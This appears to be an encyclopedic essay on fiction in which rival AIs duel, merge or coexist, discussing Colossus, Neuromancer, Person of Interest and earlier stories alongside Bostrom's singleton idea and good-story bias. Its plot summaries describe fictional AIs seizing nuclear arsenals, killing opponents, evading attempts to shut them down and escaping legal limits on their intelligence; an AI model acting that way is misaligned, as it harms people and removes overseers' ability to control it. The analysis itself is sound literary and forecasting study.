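# Duels and mergers between artificial intelligences in fiction

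## How stories with several AI systems end

Many of the best-known science fiction stories with several artificial intelligences (AIs) end when one AI defeats another or when two merge. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, an American computer in charge of the nuclear arsenal discovers that the Soviet Union has a counterpart called Guardian. The two link up, merge, and take control of the world. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute hires criminals to get it past the laws and locks that separate it from a second AI, Neuromancer. The break-in succeeds, and the two merge into a mind larger than either. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the Machine, a surveillance system that predicts terrorist attacks and other killings, fights Samaritan, a rival system that is increasing its control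 over humanity. In the final episode, the Machine destroys the last copy of Samaritan.

### Duels, mergers and coexistence

*Person of Interest* has a *duel ending*, in which the plot resolves when one AI system defeats or destroys a rival. The other two have *merger endings*, in which two or more AI systems become one or hand their power to a *joint successor*, a new AI system that the rivals design together to carry out and enforce their agreement. The labels describe how the rivalry between the machines ends, which can happen before the story is over. In *Colossus*, the computers fuse well before the end, and the rest of the film follows the struggle between the fused computer and the people who built it.

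The alternative to a duel or a merger is *coexistence*, in which several AI systems go on competing, trading or cooperating and none absorbs or eliminates the rest. Unlike those events, coexistence is an ongoing state, so a writer can stop describing it at any point without anything having finished.

Classifying these endings requires a rule for counting systems, because software is easy to copy. A company can train one model and run it on thousands of computers at once. Those copies count as one system, so deleting one is not a duel and synchronising two is not a merger. In the finale of *Person of Interest*, each side has an original and a copy, which makes four programs but only two rivals.

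Two systems are distinct if they pursue different aims, so that one can gain at the other's expense. They can be distinct even if they share an origin or code. One wealthy family planned Wintermute and Neuromancer as halves of a single entity, but Neuromancer still tries to stop the hacker who is working to unite them. Two copies of the same model, each working for a different side in a lawsuit, have opposed aims for as long as the case lasts. Researchers disagree about how much conflict such nearly identical systems would have.

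### One power or several

Scholars of international relations call a world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one centre of power, two, or more than two, according to the entry on polarity on the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Some writers call a world *multipolar* whenever two or more independent actors share power. That wider sense suits fiction better, since each of the three famous plots has exactly two machines at its centre.

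The opposite term, *singleton*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

Nothing in that definition requires a machine, or a tyrant. A democratic world republic would qualify. So would a superintelligent computer that nobody could threaten or thwart, even one that stayed almost invisible and enforced only a few background rules. A singleton can also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, much as a liberal state does, which means that AI systems could coexist underneath one. Bostrom even counts a world with no central office at all, provided that everyone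 in it has come to accept fundamentally the same values. (This fits the rule about copies. A planet full of programs with one shared aim would be a single power, however many computers they ran on.)

When two rival AI systems dominate a fictional world, a fight to the finish eliminates one of them, and a merger replaces both with a single system. These endings feel very different to an audience, but both turn a multipolar world into one with a single dominant system. The famous plots begin with two systems, so one duel or merger is enough. A story that began with ten would need nine such events.

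The surviving AI may not be a singleton in the strict sense. Colossus comes close, since it commands the missiles and dictates to governments. The Machine ends its series without a rival AI, but human governments still govern. Gibson's merged mind spans the world's computer network, while the hero goes back to his old trade.

A world with several powers can also take more than one form. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) compares three scenarios using Aristotle's question of how many people rule. A singleton is rule by one. The multipolar scenario is rule by the few, in which a few states or companies hold the most advanced AI and compete with one another. The ecosystem scenario, which Inoue traces to a 2017 interview with the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, is rule by the many, where AI agents of various kinds, people and firms all depend on one another.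 In such an *ecosystem of systems*, many different kinds of system coexist, newcomers arrive, others disappear and each adapts to the rest.

Inoue considers the ecosystem the most desirable and promising of the three, partly because an advanced AI would have reason to preserve a network that it needed for its own goals. A system that could manage without the others would not have that reason. Inoue also acknowledges that the ecosystem could break down, for instance if one agent's errors spread through the whole network. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay arguing that multipolar worlds deserve more study, describes a spectrum that runs from one central authority with a single superintelligence, through a few governmental bodies, to a decentralised web of AI agents, people and institutions. Duel and merger endings, taken to their limit, belong at the centralised end.

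### What a common ending is evidence of

Stories are weak evidence of what rival AIs would do, even if most of the ones a reader knows end in a duel or a merger. Writers and studios choose stories they think people will want to watch or read.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a "good-story bias". If our sense of which futures are realistic comes from films, television and novels, we will overrate the futures that make good stories because they feel familiar. He asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. That might be far more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. He recommended putting more confidence in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones. Bostrom supposed that fiction shapes intuitions but did not measure the effect. Christopher Noessel, who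 writes about the interfaces in science fiction, started from a similar premise in *Untold AI*, his survey of AI on screen. He reasoned that the genre helps to set public expectations of the technology, which in turn influence how people vote.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely futures with several AI systems, 20 end in a duel or a merger and most of the other 80 lead to a long, untidy coexistence. Suppose also that writers are eight times as likely to tell a story about a duel or a merger.

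| What happens | Futures | Stories per future | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel or merger | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Anything else | 80 | 1 | 80 |

Two thirds of the published stories (160 of 240) now end in a duel or a merger, although only a fifth of the futures do. The stories would mislead readers even if every writer in the example were honest and well informed.

Let *p* be the share of futures that end in a duel or a merger, and let *k* be how many times as likely writers are to tell those futures as any others. The share of stories that end that way is then *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Readers can see only the share of stories, and very different mixes of futures can produce the same share. If two thirds of stories end in a duel or a merger and writers have no preference (*k* = 1), then two thirds of futures do too. If *k* is 8, a fifth of futures do, and if *k* is 38, one in twenty do. Counting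 more stories won't help, because the count contains no information about *k*.

Fame adds a second filter. Suppose audiences remember and recommend duels and mergers twice as readily as other stories. The 160 stories with those endings then count as 320 against the other 80, so they make up four fifths of the stories people can name. "The best-known cases", such as the three at the start, have passed through both filters.

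The preference can also affect a single story while its writers are still deciding what happens. In TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells* (2016), Jonathan Nolan, who created *Person of Interest*, said he wanted "a bit of symmetry" with the first episode and emotional closure for the characters. His fellow producer Greg Plageman joked that too many fans were on edge for a finale in which everybody died. These remarks are about the human characters, so they don't prove that Samaritan had to lose for the sake of drama. They do show the kinds of things the producers considered, and neither man mentioned forecasting how surveillance systems behave.

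In the invented example, a careful reader could estimate *k* and correct for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explains why real fiction is harder in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay hosted on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, and that a story can't contain a probability distribution. A forecaster may put 30% on one outcome and 45% on another, but a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. (Yudkowsky's parody has an astronaut carrying a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.) The example of the 100 futures also assumed that writers know the full range of futures and merely favour the exciting ones. Actual writers start from what they can imagine and from other people's stories. Even a perfect correction for *k* would recover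 only what writers have imagined, which may be quite different from what is likely.

Yudkowsky thinks people treat films as historical precedents, even though they don't believe what they see. Nobody who had watched the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997. He admits to having made the same mistake with fiction himself. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had one and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of somebody who had never existed. He also complains that vivid films determine which questions people ask. Asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skips the hard part, which is working out which possibilities deserve attention. Asking "Will the AIs fight or merge?" has the same defect, because it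 excludes coexistence without giving a reason.

Serious predictions have some of the same problem as novels. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* says that predictions shaped like good fiction are more interesting to read, and so more popular. The need for accuracy can counteract this only where mistakes have serious consequences and show quickly. In the essay's example, a bad poker player soon runs out of money, whereas a venture capital fund can go on for a decade or two despite glaring errors. Bad predictions about rival superintelligences seem much more likely to persist like the fund than to fail quickly.

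The opposite mistake is to conclude that an ending won't happen just because it is convenient for storytellers. In the invented example, a fifth of the futures end in a duel or a merger. Good-story bias is a reason to discount the stories as evidence, so the probability has to be estimated from other evidence. Someone who had never seen a film and had arrived at 20% on other grounds should stay at 20%.

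Bostrom warned about good stories, but he also expects a future that sounds like one. He called it an open question whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but thought it "more likely true than not", for reasons unrelated to drama. Human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. Some problems, such as arms races, may have no solution while many independent powers remain. Whoever gains a decisive lead in a technology such as AI could also use it to stop others from catching up. On the other side, he noted that cryptography may make centralised control harder. His reasons support the prediction of a single power more than any particular account of how it would arise. A singleton could grow out of a treaty or a gradual agreement on values, without any machine defeating or absorbing another.

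In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, Amnon Eden (2016) complains that critics in public arguments about superintelligence often attack the plots of films instead of answering researchers' hypotheses, most of which reject the robot uprising. Neither a silly plot nor ridicule of it is evidence about whether the danger is real. Eden also grants that some science fiction has greatly helped people understand how AI might behave.

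Two questions can't be answered from the stories alone. The first is whether these endings come from the needs of storytelling or from something about rival AI systems that theory would lead us to expect even without fiction. The second is what the endings omit about a world in which many systems go on competing, trading and adapting to one another without a final outcome.

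## 1950 to 1977: linked computers, and Colossus joins Guardian

By 1967, when few people had ever used a computer, writers had already imagined artificial intelligences duelling, merging and coexisting. Four short stories and a novel by Stanisław Lem together include all three. The best-known merger of the period is in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), mostly because Universal Pictures made it into a film.

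### Five endings, 1950 to 1967

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) ends in coexistence. Computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four regions, and together they have ended war and unemployment. Then small problems appear, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a mine producing too little. Stephen Byerley, the politician who co-ordinates the regions, wonders whether people are disobeying the Machines to make their own region richer than the rest. According to LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*, he also notices that several of the people involved have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead explains the errors by the First Law of Robotics, which COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* gives in the form that no Machine may harm humanity. In her explanation, the Machines have worked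 out that humanity would suffer without them, so they cause the errors on purpose, each just large enough to reduce an opponent's influence.

The regional Machines never oppose one another in the story. If systems count as distinct only when their aims differ, Asimov's world has a single power spread over several computers. The story also has very little drama, and the website Asimov Reviews calls it weak and largely uninteresting, complaining that it has no action or movement.

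Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) ends just as a fight between machines is starting. During a nuclear war, the American side has let automatic underground factories design robots that kill Soviet soldiers. The factories begin to make robots that pass for human, including a wounded soldier, a small boy with a teddy bear and a type nobody has identified. The American Major Hendricks learns that the unidentified type is Tasso, the woman he has just sent off in a rocket to the American base on the Moon. As more Tassos close in on him, he realises that the bomb she used earlier was designed to destroy other types of robot, and this makes him feel a little better.

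Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) is a story of about a page in which engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion inhabited planets. One man asks the resulting machine whether there is a God, and it answers that there is now. When another man lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. People decide on the merger, and the computers have no conflict beforehand.

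In Lem's *The Invincible* (1964), machines compete until one kind survives, but no ruler emerges. A starship lands on Regis III, a planet whose continents are lifeless, to find out what happened to its sister ship. A scientist on board works out that visitors abandoned machines there millions of years ago, and that the machines kept copying and changing themselves as they competed for energy and materials. The large, clever ones lost to tiny metal insects, each close to mindless, which gather into clouds when threatened and use magnetic fields to erase the memories of people and computers. The cloud is an example of *emergent behavior*, a large-scale pattern that many local interactions produce with nobody directing it. Its ancestors eliminated their rivals, as in a duel, but over a vast stretch of time and without a plan. The cloud is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because nothing in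 it makes decisions.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the merger happened more than a century before the story opens. The Cold War became a world war too complicated for people to run, so the Chinese, the Russians and the Americans each built a giant computer to fight it. The computers became conscious and linked into one, AM, which killed everyone except five people and has been torturing them underground for 109 years. Ellison spends only a few lines on the merger, since the story is about the torture.

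Jones had the same idea slightly earlier. The British edition of *Colossus* came out in 1966, and Kirkus Reviews gives January 12, 1967 as the release date of the edition it reviewed, about two months before Ellison's story appeared in a magazine. Unlike Ellison, Jones made the merger a main event and described how it happened.

### How Colossus joins Guardian

Jones's Colossus is a computer under the Rocky Mountains with sole control of the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. According to the technology site Hackaday, Jones certainly named it after the codebreaking computer at Bletchley Park, whose existence Britain kept secret until the mid-1970s. The President is glad to be rid of the responsibility, and his government expects an unemotional machine to make the world safer. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019)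 recounts an exchange in which a colleague says that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein* and Forbin replies that everybody else should have to read it.

Colossus's builders designed it so that nobody could switch it off, because a deterrent works better if the enemy knows that no bribe, panic or change of heart can stop it. In Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, the computer has its own nuclear reactor and a moat of radiation. Noessel, who reviewed the film in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, points out that it can launch the missiles but can't aim them, a limit that matters later.

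In the film, Colossus's first action is to warn "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM" and give coordinates in the Soviet Union. The director of the CIA admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but didn't know what it was. Shortly afterwards the Soviets announce that their own system, Guardian, is running. Forbin has already told the press that Colossus has more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices monitoring transmissions worldwide, which prepares the audience for the discovery. Events run in the same order in the novel, where one of Forbin's senior mathematicians is also a Soviet spy. That might help to explain why the two machines are so alike.

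Colossus then asks for a line to Guardian. In the novel, the request troubles Forbin because a computer of his design shouldn't be able to ask for anything, and the publisher's description at Orion Books repeats the word "asks" for emphasis. He agrees anyway, reasoning that talking to the enemy's computer could be part of defending the country, and Guardian makes the same request of its own builders. The film gives the politicians a more cynical motive. The President hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do, and Hackaday presumes that the Soviets agree for the same reason.

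In the film, Colossus and Guardian begin their conversation with multiplication tables (2 × 1 = 2). Arithmetic is a sensible place to start, though the people watching these first exchanges find them funny. Enemies built the two machines in secret, so the machines have no code in common, but both must get the same answer to two times one. Each can work out the other's symbols from a few sums it already knows, then use those symbols to define new ones.

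In the film, Colossus and Guardian reach calculus in less than an hour. Within a few hours, Forbin tells the President that the printout contains a new statement in gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe, and that science seems to be advancing by centuries in seconds. Then the machines switch to a protocol that no human can interpret. In the novel, too, they trade theories beyond human knowledge, faster than either side can follow. Noessel complains in Sci-fi Interfaces that the film talks about this intelligence without really demonstrating it, so viewers have to take Forbin's word for it.

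The President and the Soviet leader now worry that military secrets are passing down the line, and they agree to cut it. Colossus and Guardian demand that the leaders restore it. When they refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The two machines want the same thing and are attacking the governments that stand in their way, but to anyone watching on radar, this would look like the start of the war that both machines exist to prevent.

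In the novel, the computers refuse to shoot the missiles down until their link is restored. The leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, the link is restored in time for Colossus to stop the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets can't restore their end quickly enough to save a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. Both governments then lie about what happened. The Americans report that a test missile veered off course and self-destructed, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

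Forbin arranges to meet his Soviet counterpart, Dr Kuprin, in the hope of regaining control. The film's machines find out. They order Forbin home and, by threatening Moscow with a missile, force Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, whom Colossus considers redundant. Two computers needed two chief designers, and the system they are turning into needs only one. (In the novel, where his name is Kupri, Guardian has him executed for "anti-machine activities".)

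Colossus gets the humans to build it a voice, which it uses to announce that it has fused with Guardian. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, the film's merged machine calls itself Unity, then World Control when it addresses the public, but keeps the Colossus logo. It orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it doesn't yet control. Because it can't aim the missiles itself, human crews have to open them up to do it, and Forbin's side uses the opportunity to replace the triggers with fakes. The machine appears not to notice the swap, but it catches programmers trying to overload it with a doctored test program and has them shot.

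The film ends with a worldwide broadcast in which World Control declares that it has prevented war, as its builders intended, and offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It has known about the fake triggers all along, and as a demonstration it detonates two missiles where they stand, killing thousands of people. In the novel, it sets off a sabotaged warhead in an American silo and then, because it controls both countries' arsenals, destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

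The machine has also designed a larger computer, which will displace the entire population of the Isle of Wight in the novel and of Crete in the film. The machine tells Forbin that he will come to love it. In the film he answers "Never!", and the novel ends with the same word followed by a question mark.

### What the merger does for the plot

The merger alone turns Jones's Cold War story into a story about people and a machine. It reduces the four parties (two governments and their computers) to two, the machine and everybody else. Washington and Moscow, which built the computers to frighten each other, now share cover stories and a plan for sabotage.

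The merger also removes the reason for having either computer. America and the Soviet Union needed Colossus and Guardian to deter each other from attacking. Once a single system controls both arsenals, neither country has an enemy to deter, but the system still has the weapons and its instructions to keep the peace, and the only people it can threaten are those it was supposed to protect.

For a short time the two machines balance each other, since each can destroy the other's country. If Guardian had stayed independent, Forbin could have asked it to shoot down anything Colossus launched, and the governments could have set the machines against each other or waited for them to disagree. Each computer needs people to aim missiles and build hardware, so each might have treated its own people better than its rival did, to keep them working. The book would have been longer and messier, with much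 less sense of doom.

The merger leaves Jones without a second machine for Colossus to talk to, so Forbin takes over that role. Colossus keeps him under something close to house arrest and uses him as its spokesman, and their conversations make up much of the later story. Forbin persuades Colossus that humans need regular sex, something it doesn't understand, and so gets private visits from a fellow scientist, Cleo Markham, who carries messages to the resistance. A story about one captive and one captor is far easier to write and film than one about two computers and two governments bargaining in pairs.

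*Colossus: The Forbin Project* was not a hit. It cost about $2 million, and the American cinemas that *Variety* tracked took in $308,828. Dave Kehr of the *Chicago Reader* liked the script but thought it lacked "an effective ending". The merger settles the computers' rivalry, but the film ends with the machine in control and its struggle with people unresolved.

### Whether the machines have a reason to merge

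The merger of Colossus and Guardian is convenient for the writer, but whether it also makes sense for the characters depends on what the two computers want.

If each computer wants to prevent war, which is how Colossus describes its own purpose at the end of the film, then the two have had the same aim from the start and were never rivals, though their owners were. Neither gives up anything it cares about by joining the other. The missile crisis supports this reading, especially in the novel. Colossus lets a missile fly towards Texas as a bargaining chip, which a computer whose aim was to defend America would not do. Guardian does the same to the Soviet Union.

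If each machine instead puts its own country first, both would still gain from the link. Each has to guess whether the other is about to strike, and a wrong guess could start a war that ruins both countries. An open line reduces the guessing but doesn't remove it, because either machine could send reassuring messages while it prepared an attack. Bargaining theorists call this a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can rely on the other to keep it. Putting both arsenals under one system solves the problem because there is no longer a separate party that could break the deal.

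The humans give the computers a further motive when they cut the line, tamper with the missiles and try to crash the system, because a disabled computer can't prevent a war or defend a country. The same people therefore threaten both Colossus and Guardian, whatever the computers' other differences. Noessel's review in Sci-fi Interfaces connects the computer's conduct with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, because better hardware and more resources help with almost any goal. His examples include Colossus upgrading its own hardware, seizing weapons and controlling people through murder. He doesn't list the merger, but it would fit, since it adds Guardian's arsenal and computing power to Colossus's own.

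Noessel finds the story "very much" believable, provided one accepts that general artificial intelligence is possible and that Colossus has the goal of preventing war. His one big exception is that the engineers left themselves no way to unplug it. The idea that two such systems "might choose to merge" passes what he calls a gut check, but he doesn't argue for it separately. He also finds it believable that Colossus would be more interested in Guardian than in humans, partly because it could learn a lot from an "adversarial" relationship. That would give Colossus a reason to keep Guardian as an adversary rather than merge with it.

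The merger is the weak point of the story, because neither version explains why the computers become one system instead of remaining allies. They could have kept the line open, shared what they knew and continued to threaten their governments together, as they do successfully during the missile crisis. Whatever leads them to merge happens in the protocol that no human can read, so neither Forbin nor the audience learns what the machines offered each other.

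Colossus then announces the merger in its own voice. Hackaday notes that the film shows even less of Guardian than of Colossus. After the merger, Colossus keeps its name and Guardian has no separate voice, so from outside the merger looks the same as a conquest in which Guardian lost quietly. Jones gave his machines good reasons to co-operate against their operators, but readers have only Colossus's word that the two merged by consent.

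### The merger as a Cold War story

Jones's two sides mirror each other closely. Each country builds a defence computer in secret, each computer asks for the same link, each fires one missile, and in the film each government invents a cover story. In this reading, the computers discover within hours what many people suspected about the Cold War, that the two military establishments had more in common with each other than with the people they were protecting, and they take this to its limit by merging.

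The plot also satirizes deterrence. Both governments want a threat that nobody can call off, and they get the peace they were promised only because a single authority ends up with all the weapons. Colossus illustrates Bostrom's arms-race argument for a singleton, but it rules without the consent of the governed.

The fears were reasonable, as the American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 nuclear weapons two years before the film, according to Sci-fi Interfaces. But Noessel points out that people got through the Cold War, "if just barely", without a machine dictator. He credits public education, some fearmongering, years of statesmanship and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm.

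The real superpowers threatened each other, traded and signed treaties for about four decades without fighting a nuclear war or merging, until the Soviet Union broke up, largely for internal reasons. Their long and frightening coexistence is only a partial guide to what computers would do, because two pieces of software could perhaps merge in an afternoon, which the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't have done even if they had wanted to.

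### The sequels

Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) picks up the story five years later, although a remark in the first novel seems to place that book in the 1990s and the second is set in the twenty-second century. The merged machine is called Colossus and has no rival on Earth. According to Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus*, it has banned art and keeps everyone under constant surveillance. A movement called the Sect worships it as a god and hunts for traitors, while a secret Fellowship is trying to destroy it. Colossus is still curious about people. Dellinger describes an experiment to find out whether an artist would give up his life to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does.

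Some people have therefore come to love the machine, as predicted, and Forbin has become a kind of apostle. Cleo, now his wife, helps to lead the resistance. The resistance is too weak to win alone, and since the merger there has been no other computer to help it, so Jones brings in Martians, who contact the rebels by radio and say they fear Colossus will extend its rule to Mars. Forbin joins the plot after Colossus imprisons Cleo, and the rebels use Martian instructions to strip the machine of its memory. They learn too late that Colossus had foreseen a threat from Mars and was preparing to meet it, and that the Martians are already on their way to an Earth with no defence.

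This resembles the end of a duel, with people acting for the winning side. It also shows a danger of relying on one system for everything. If Guardian had still existed as a separate machine, Earth would have had a second line of defence after losing Colossus.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) the Martians arrive as two black spheres, which turn out to be the living moons Phobos and Deimos. They want half of Earth's oxygen to shield them from the radiation of an exploding star, and taking it would kill about a quarter of humanity. Forbin's objection means nothing to the Martians, whose logic Dellinger calls as machinelike as that of Colossus. So the people who brought Colossus down secretly repair it, and it regains control of enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world if the Martians refuse to back down.

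Colossus then decides to let the Martians have the oxygen. It has calculated that the Sun will one day swallow Earth but not Mars, and that humans will need somewhere to go. Forbin takes an old warship out to attack the oxygen collector, destroys it, and dies. With the collector gone, Colossus and the Martians negotiate a much slower transfer that will let life on Earth carry on undisturbed.

The trilogy ends, oddly, with a deal between Colossus and the Martians, two armed powers with opposed interests, and each stays on its own planet. The Martians aren't artificial, so this isn't strictly coexistence between AI systems. Colossus continues to care for humanity until people have learned enough to look after themselves.

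## 1982 to 2000: Neuromancer and the merger as transformation

The merged mind at the end of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is a different kind of being from the two systems that formed it, and it has little interest in people. It could perhaps take over the world, as Colossus and Guardian do through their merger, but it gives no orders and makes no threats. The science fiction writer Eileen Gunn (2022), in *William Gibson's Neuromancer*, describes the novel's AIs as breaking their bonds with humans and looking elsewhere for intellectual companionship.

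### Why there are two systems

Wintermute and Neuromancer belong to Tessier-Ashpool, a family company whose members live in a maze-like villa on a space station and take turns being thawed from cryogenic sleep to run the business. Marie-France Tessier, one of the founders, had both AIs built. According to her daughter 3Jane, she wanted a symbiosis in which the AIs would make the company's decisions for the family. Her husband, Ashpool, disagreed and murdered her, and the family lost its direction.

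The law is also an obstacle to the merger. The Turing police, named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing, limit how intelligent an AI may become, and their job includes preventing two AIs from joining into a more capable one. One character says that every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", which goes off as soon as the AI starts working out how to make itself smarter.

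Gibson never says outright why Marie-France had two AIs built instead of one. The literature teacher Dean Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, supposes that the police forbade her plan and that this left the AIs cut off. *Something Bigger*, an unsigned student essay, proposes that she split the mind deliberately to get it past the rules. In this reading, Wintermute is driven to merge but can't know why, so technically it isn't trying to become smarter. Neuromancer understands itself well enough to improve but has no wish to. This ingenious theory would explain why Marie-France gave one of her machines an urge to do something illegal, but it is a guess, because she is dead before the story starts and leaves no such explanation.

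### What each system wants

Wintermute is a planner. It can sort a lot of information very quickly, and it is good at getting people to do things. It once persuaded an eight-year-old boy to hide a key that it would need years later, then killed him so that nobody would find out. It admits that it doesn't have much personality. To talk to Case, the hacker at the centre of the novel, it has to borrow the faces of people he knows and build the scenery out of his memories.

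Neuromancer has its own face, that of a laughing boy on a beach, and it can preserve people. The Dixie Flatline, a dead hacker, survives as a fixed recording that knows what it is and finds this depressing, whereas the people Neuromancer preserves believe they are alive. One is Linda Lee, Case's murdered girlfriend. Taciuch points out that Neuromancer doesn't know her thoughts and can't stop her from running into the sea. Case eventually decides that Wintermute was "hive mind, decision maker" while Neuromancer was personality and immortality.

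Wintermute and Neuromancer disagree about merging. Wintermute compares its desire to merge to the compulsion that sends salmon upstream, and can only guess at the reason. It expects to become part of something bigger and to stop existing as itself, which doesn't seem to bother it. Neuromancer expects the merger to kill them both and tries to prevent it. Taciuch wonders whether Neuromancer is following its programming or wants to survive. Both could be true, since Marie-France may have built it to want to survive.

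Neuromancer's resistance is oddly gentle. When Case is connected to the computer network, the AI traps his mind on the beach with Linda and offers him a life there while his body lies brain-dead, but he chooses to leave. As *Something Bigger* observes, Neuromancer never tries to kill Case or his colleagues, though Wintermute takes over nearby machines to kill the Turing agents who arrest Case.

Wintermute and Neuromancer never bargain. Wintermute offers no share in decisions and no guarantee that anything of Neuromancer will survive, and Neuromancer asks for neither. So their merger doesn't solve a commitment problem, as a merger of two nuclear arsenals might. Wintermute wants the merger, Neuromancer doesn't, and Wintermute prevails because the burglars it recruits succeed.

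### Why the machines need burglars

Marie-France's design prevents Wintermute from knowing the password that will release it. A person has to speak the word to a jewelled head that serves as a terminal in the villa, while a hacker breaks through the AIs' electronic defences. Wintermute needs people to make a link that has never existed, whereas Colossus needed them to restore one that their governments had cut.

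Wintermute first constructs an artificial personality called Armitage in the mind of Corto, a soldier who has gone mad after a disastrous mission. Armitage then hires the team. Case once stole from his bosses, who damaged his nervous system so that he couldn't enter cyberspace, the shared visual world through which people use the network. Armitage pays to have him repaired. Molly, a bodyguard with blades under her fingernails, will enter the villa on foot. Peter Riviera, who can project illusions, must charm 3Jane into letting him in. The team also steals the recording of the Dixie Flatline's mind, which will advise Case on using a Chinese military virus against the defences.

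The plan goes wrong. Armitage's old personality returns, and Wintermute lets him die in space. Riviera changes sides, Molly is injured and captured, and Case has to enter the villa himself with Maelcum, a pilot from an orbital Rastafarian colony. The plan now depends on 3Jane, who knows the password and has no obvious reason to give it up. She speaks it after Case tells her that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but that it will at least change something.

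### What the merged mind says

Some time later, the new entity appears on a screen in Case's hotel room, with a face that Wintermute used to borrow. It says it is now the matrix, the whole of cyberspace, and no longer Wintermute. Case asks whether it runs the world now, and whether it is God. "Things aren't different," it answers. "Things are things." The reply undercuts the promise of change that Case had used to get the password.

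When Case asks the merged mind what it does all day, it says that it talks to its own kind. It has already found another such mind, in a series of transmissions from the Centauri system that were recorded in the 1970s but that nobody on Earth could recognise until the merged mind existed. The Centauri system is more than four light years away, so under known physics a question and its answer would take over eight years. Any rivalry between the two minds would therefore be slow, and it would take even longer for one to absorb the other.

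The entity may be one of Bostrom's almost invisible singletons, since it pervades the network and could alter the Turing police's records. But Gibson never tests it against an opponent, and it seems to have no plans for the human world.

Case gets his money, spends it on new organs and a new computer, and finds work. Molly leaves him. *Antimancer* (Csicsery-Ronay, 1995) quotes the critic John Christie, who says that Case "is still a working stiff". But on a later visit to cyberspace, Case sees three small figures in the distance: the boy from the beach, Linda, and himself. A copy of him has stayed with her after all, and Neuromancer's fear that the copy would die may have been at least partly mistaken.

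### How the sequels undo the merger

Gibson added the last sentence of *Neuromancer*, "He never saw Molly again", to stop himself from writing a sequel, according to the William Gibson wiki on Fandom. But he published a sequel, *Count Zero*, in 1986. It is set seven years after the merger, and many entities in cyberspace have replaced the single mind. They present themselves as the *loa*, the spirits of Haitian voodoo, and they speak through human followers and make deals with them. Beauvoir, a believer, explains that this is a street religion, concerned with getting things done and not with salvation.

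One of the entities, the Boxmaker, lives in the family's abandoned computers and uses robot arms to arrange scraps of bone, lace and circuitry in boxes, in the style of the American artist Joseph Cornell. It tells Marly, an art dealer who has tracked it down, that the others won't speak to it and that they plot with men who take them for gods. Yadav's thesis on the spiritual side of the trilogy, *Cyberpunk's not dead* (2023), identifies the Boxmaker as a remnant of Wintermute. Csicsery-Ronay thinks it fills Neuromancer's place, because it works with memory. If the merger was a real transformation, the question of which AI the Boxmaker came from may have no answer.

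*Count Zero* gives no reason for the break-up. Gibson told an interviewer only that "the center couldn't hold" (quoted by Csicsery-Ronay). Yadav links the single mind's disappearance to its contact with another planetary intelligence. The two accounts fit together in the third novel, *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988). One of the loa tells Angie Mitchell, a young woman who can enter cyberspace without equipment, that the centre failed once the single mind had come to know its counterpart. The fragments then looked for forms to take, and voodoo suited them best. How the contact broke up the mind remains unexplained. At the end of the book, Angie and several companions, now living inside a device that holds an approximation of all cyberspace, set off to meet the Centauri mind.

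The sequels therefore turn a merger ending into something close to coexistence, which few well-known stories do. The fragments have different habits, some don't speak to each other, and none has absorbed the rest in the seven years between the first two books. When Josef Virek, a billionaire whose diseased body survives in a vat, tries to gain immortality by moving into the Boxmaker's hardware, one of the loa kills him.

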